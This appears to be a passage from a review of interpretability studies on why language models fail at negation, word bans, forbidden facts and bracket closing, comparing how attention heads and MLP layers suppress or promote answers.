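Given "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model may prefer "frog" to "dog". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested six base models with about 7–9 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained "not", and the other had a word such as "indeed" in its place. The models chose the right answer for 92–97% of the positive prompts but only 45–58% of the negated ones.

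The word "not" moved the models' logit difference towards the right answer in 95–98% of the pairs, which Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity. If the logit for "frog" is 6 higher than the logit for "dog" with "indeed" and 1 higher with "not", the model is sensitive to the negation but still wrongly answers "frog".

Zhou and colleagues blame attention heads in the later layers that promote words associated with "amphibian" whether or not the prompt negates it. To test this, they picked a layer and, from there on, let the last token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which mostly switches the heads off. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose in every model:

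| Model | All heads active | Late heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

These results are for the best starting layer in each model, which was chosen on the same prompts used to measure the gains, so the true gains are probably somewhat smaller. The best layer was always in the second half of the model.

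Zhou and colleagues also studied how the middle layers get negation right. The model could promote animals in general and then suppress the amphibians, or it could build a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes suitable animals directly. They call these suppression and construction. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found the following steps:

1. By layer 4, attention has moved information about "not" to the position of the word it negates.
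2. Around layer 14, attention carries the combined meaning to the end of the prompt. Switching off attention in these layers sharply reduced accuracy.
3. MLPs in roughly layers 17 to 25 promote answers that fit the negated meaning.

A comparison of construction and suppression used a language model to examine the tokens that attention raised and lowered most in layers 10 to 18. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one layer raised a word related to the meaning of the whole negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas". In more than 30%, at least one layer lowered a word related to the concept being negated, such as "Europeans" when the prompt excluded Europe. Both effects were most common at layer 14.

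Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger role. The evidence that the model does both is good, but the ranking is less certain because they counted examples rather than comparing effects on the logits. Far more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", so matches for construction are easier to find.

### Telling a model not to use a word

An instruction such as "Do not use the word 'Paris'" asks for suppression explicitly. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct follows it. The test consisted of 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, and the instruction banned that answer. Rana first measured the word's probability without the ban, then sampled 16 answers to each prompt with it. (The revised version of the paper corrects errors in the first and reruns all the experiments.)

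| Probability without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the banned word |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 44% |

On average, the ban fails most often when the banned word was most probable without it, though individual prompts vary widely. Among prompts in the last row, the ban lowered the word's probability by 0.90 when the model's most likely answer avoided the word, but by only 0.19 when that answer used it. This difference is partly due to the definition of failure, which counts a prompt only if the word stays probable.

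The word's probability takes shape in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana used direct logit attribution to measure what the final layer added to the logit of the banned word on the prompts in the last row:

| Outcome | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Model obeys the ban | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| Model breaks the ban | −0.8 | +12.4 |

Attention suppresses the banned word whether or not the ban works, though slightly less when it fails. The MLP's contribution differs far more between the two groups, by about 2.8 compared with 0.4 for attention. Without the ban, the two groups had nearly identical contributions. Whether the model obeys therefore seems to depend more on how strongly the MLP still promotes the word than on how strongly attention suppresses it. However, the MLP figure is a total over thousands of neurons, so it could include changes in suppression neurons, which are common in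 the last layers. Rana also used raw logits, so part of each contribution may be a shift shared by all tokens.

Mentioning a word in order to ban it can make the model more likely to use it. This happened in 27% of failures, compared with 13% of successes. In another 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 0.1 but not by enough to prevent it, and in the remaining 33% it made little difference. Rana also tested whether bans fail because the model attends more to the banned word than to "Do not". It did so in 90% of failures but also in 93% of successes, so this can't explain why the ban fails.

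In an activation patching test, Rana replaced the residual stream at the end of the prompt with the one from a run without the ban. This had no effect up to layer 17. In the final layer, it raised the banned word's probability by 0.38 on prompts where the model had obeyed, so the late residual stream carries the suppression. On prompts where the model had disobeyed, the same replacement at layer 24 lowered the probability by 0.15. The sample drew equally from all five rows of the table, so it included relatively many failures on words that were unlikely to begin with, where mentioning the word tends to backfire.

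### Many suppressors, no single mechanism

*Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, looked for the individual components that suppress a forbidden word in Llama 2 chat models. It gave the models statements to complete, such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", with a prompt that forbade either the right answer, "California", or an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average.

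They divided the 7-billion-parameter model into 1,057 components: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. In the run that forbade "Florida", they then replaced components' outputs with those from the run that forbade "California", counting only direct effects on the prediction. Replacing 35 components (28 heads and seven MLP layers) suppressed the right answer as much as replacing all 1,057. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34. The other components can still matter, because some of them raise the forbidden answer and can offset others that lower it.

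The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word an average of 20% of their attention, while the other heads averaged under 1%. Their output-value weights also tended to lower the logit of the token they attended to. They attended to the forbidden word more when it was the right answer, so the ban alone can't determine where all of them attend. Copy suppression heads would behave similarly, since they respond to tokens that the model is about to predict.

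But the 35 components don't all follow one rule. The strongest head gave the forbidden word 57% of its attention, while another head in the group gave it 0.04%. A head outside the group attended to the word more than that second head did and had more suppressive weights. Wang and colleagues couldn't fully explain the attention of even one suppressing head, and described the mechanisms as closer to messy heuristics than to a simple algorithm.

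### When late layers correct a mistake

Late layers can also turn a wrong preference into a right answer. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied this in 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 278 pairs of contexts that call for opposite answers. As an invented example, one context might be "The policy allows sharing the file" and the other "The policy forbids sharing the file", with "yes" and "no" as the answers. At each layer, Deng used the logit lens to compute

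D = [z(yes) − z(no)] in the first context − [z(yes) − z(no)] in the second

The subtraction removes any general preference for "yes". If "yes" leads by 1 in the first context and by 2 in the second, D is −1 and the model favors "yes" more in the wrong context. If "yes" later leads by 3 in the first and trails by 2 in the second, D is +5 and the model distinguishes the two contexts correctly.

The models got at least 97% of the pairs right at the output, but D often favoured the wrong answer somewhere between 25% and 90% of the way through the layers. Deng calls this the "wrong-dip". To check whether it was an artefact of the logit lens, Deng transplanted the middle-layer residual stream into a neutral prompt and let the model continue from there. The transplanted state also favoured the wrong answer, but in Llama 3 the effect was only 0.023, compared with 0.72 when measured with the logit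 lens. An exaggeration this large is a reason to be cautious about every result that depends on the logit lens, including the late decline in letter counting.

Deng then switched off what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. In a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy on the pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. This changed 11% of answers in the third of pairs with the deepest dips and none in the third with the shallowest. On a second task, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%. The last layers therefore correct some answers, but most pairs with a deep dip had the right answer without them.

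Instruction tuning deepened the dip in Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion parameters and, slightly, in Mistral-7B, but made it shallower in Llama-3-8B. Model size alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model relies on late correction. D is calculated from logit differences, so it doesn't show whether the late layers lower the wrong answer's logit or raise the right one's.

A late change in a model's prediction does not by itself indicate failure. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) describes models that process both images and text, where late layers sometimes replace a confident prediction based on the image with one that fits the text. Such changes also occur when the final answer is correct, so the paper's remedy restores the earlier prediction only to the extent that there are signs of a harmful override.

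### Errors that come from promotion

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) trace bracket errors to promotion rather than suppression. They tested seven models, with 124 million to seven billion parameters, on closing one to four brackets in a line of code. Each number of closing brackets is a single token, so the model only has to choose among four. All the models could close one or two brackets, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

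Rai and colleagues used each head's and neuron's direct effect on the logits to check which of the four tokens it favoured. A few heads were reliable across several bracket counts. One head in CodeLlama-7B chose correctly almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. Most components were right for only one count and often promoted wrong tokens along with the right one, a pattern they call "noisy promotion". For example, one CodeLlama neuron promotes three and four closing brackets together. Rai and colleagues argue that errors occur when the many unreliable components outweigh the few reliable ones.

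One test of this was to multiply the outputs of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. With ten heads strengthened, GPT-2 XL's accuracy rose from 0% to about 100% on both the three-bracket and four-bracket tasks. GPT-2 small still failed on the four-bracket task. The prompts within each task differed only in a three-digit number, so the improvement may be smaller on real code.

The result shows that a model can have a working mechanism and still give the wrong answer, and that strengthening the mechanism is enough to fix it. Suppression may still play a part, because a head counts as accurate if it favours the right token over the other three, which it can do by lowering the scores of those three. Rai and colleagues also acknowledge that their additive approach may miss mechanisms that suppress noise.

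### How the failures might arise

In all these cases, different parts of a model support different answers, and the final prediction depends on the relative strength of that support. An answer can lose without being suppressed. The forbidden-word studies give the clearest evidence of components lowering a particular answer, while the bracket errors and the late heads in the negation study mainly involve promoting wrong answers.

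The studies describe trained models, so they can't show how the behaviour developed. A late component that suppresses the correct letter count might have formed because it helps on other text. Datta and colleagues suggest that the preference for "1" comes from training on ordinary language, where a letter usually appears only once in a word, but they didn't examine the training data or earlier checkpoints.

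Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 2. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off, much like the dip in the indirect object task. They take this as a sign that heads promoting the wrong answer form early. The model was also sensitive to "not" from early in training. Neither result shows which components were active at each checkpoint, so the order in which the heads and the negation mechanism developed is still unknown.

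Deng's fine-tuning experiment shows that a model can learn a task without relying on late correction. Ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave perfect accuracy on new examples but increased the dip, measured by transplanting the residual stream, from 0.13 to 0.36. Adding a penalty for wrong preferences in the middle layers gave the same accuracy and reduced the dip to 0.04.
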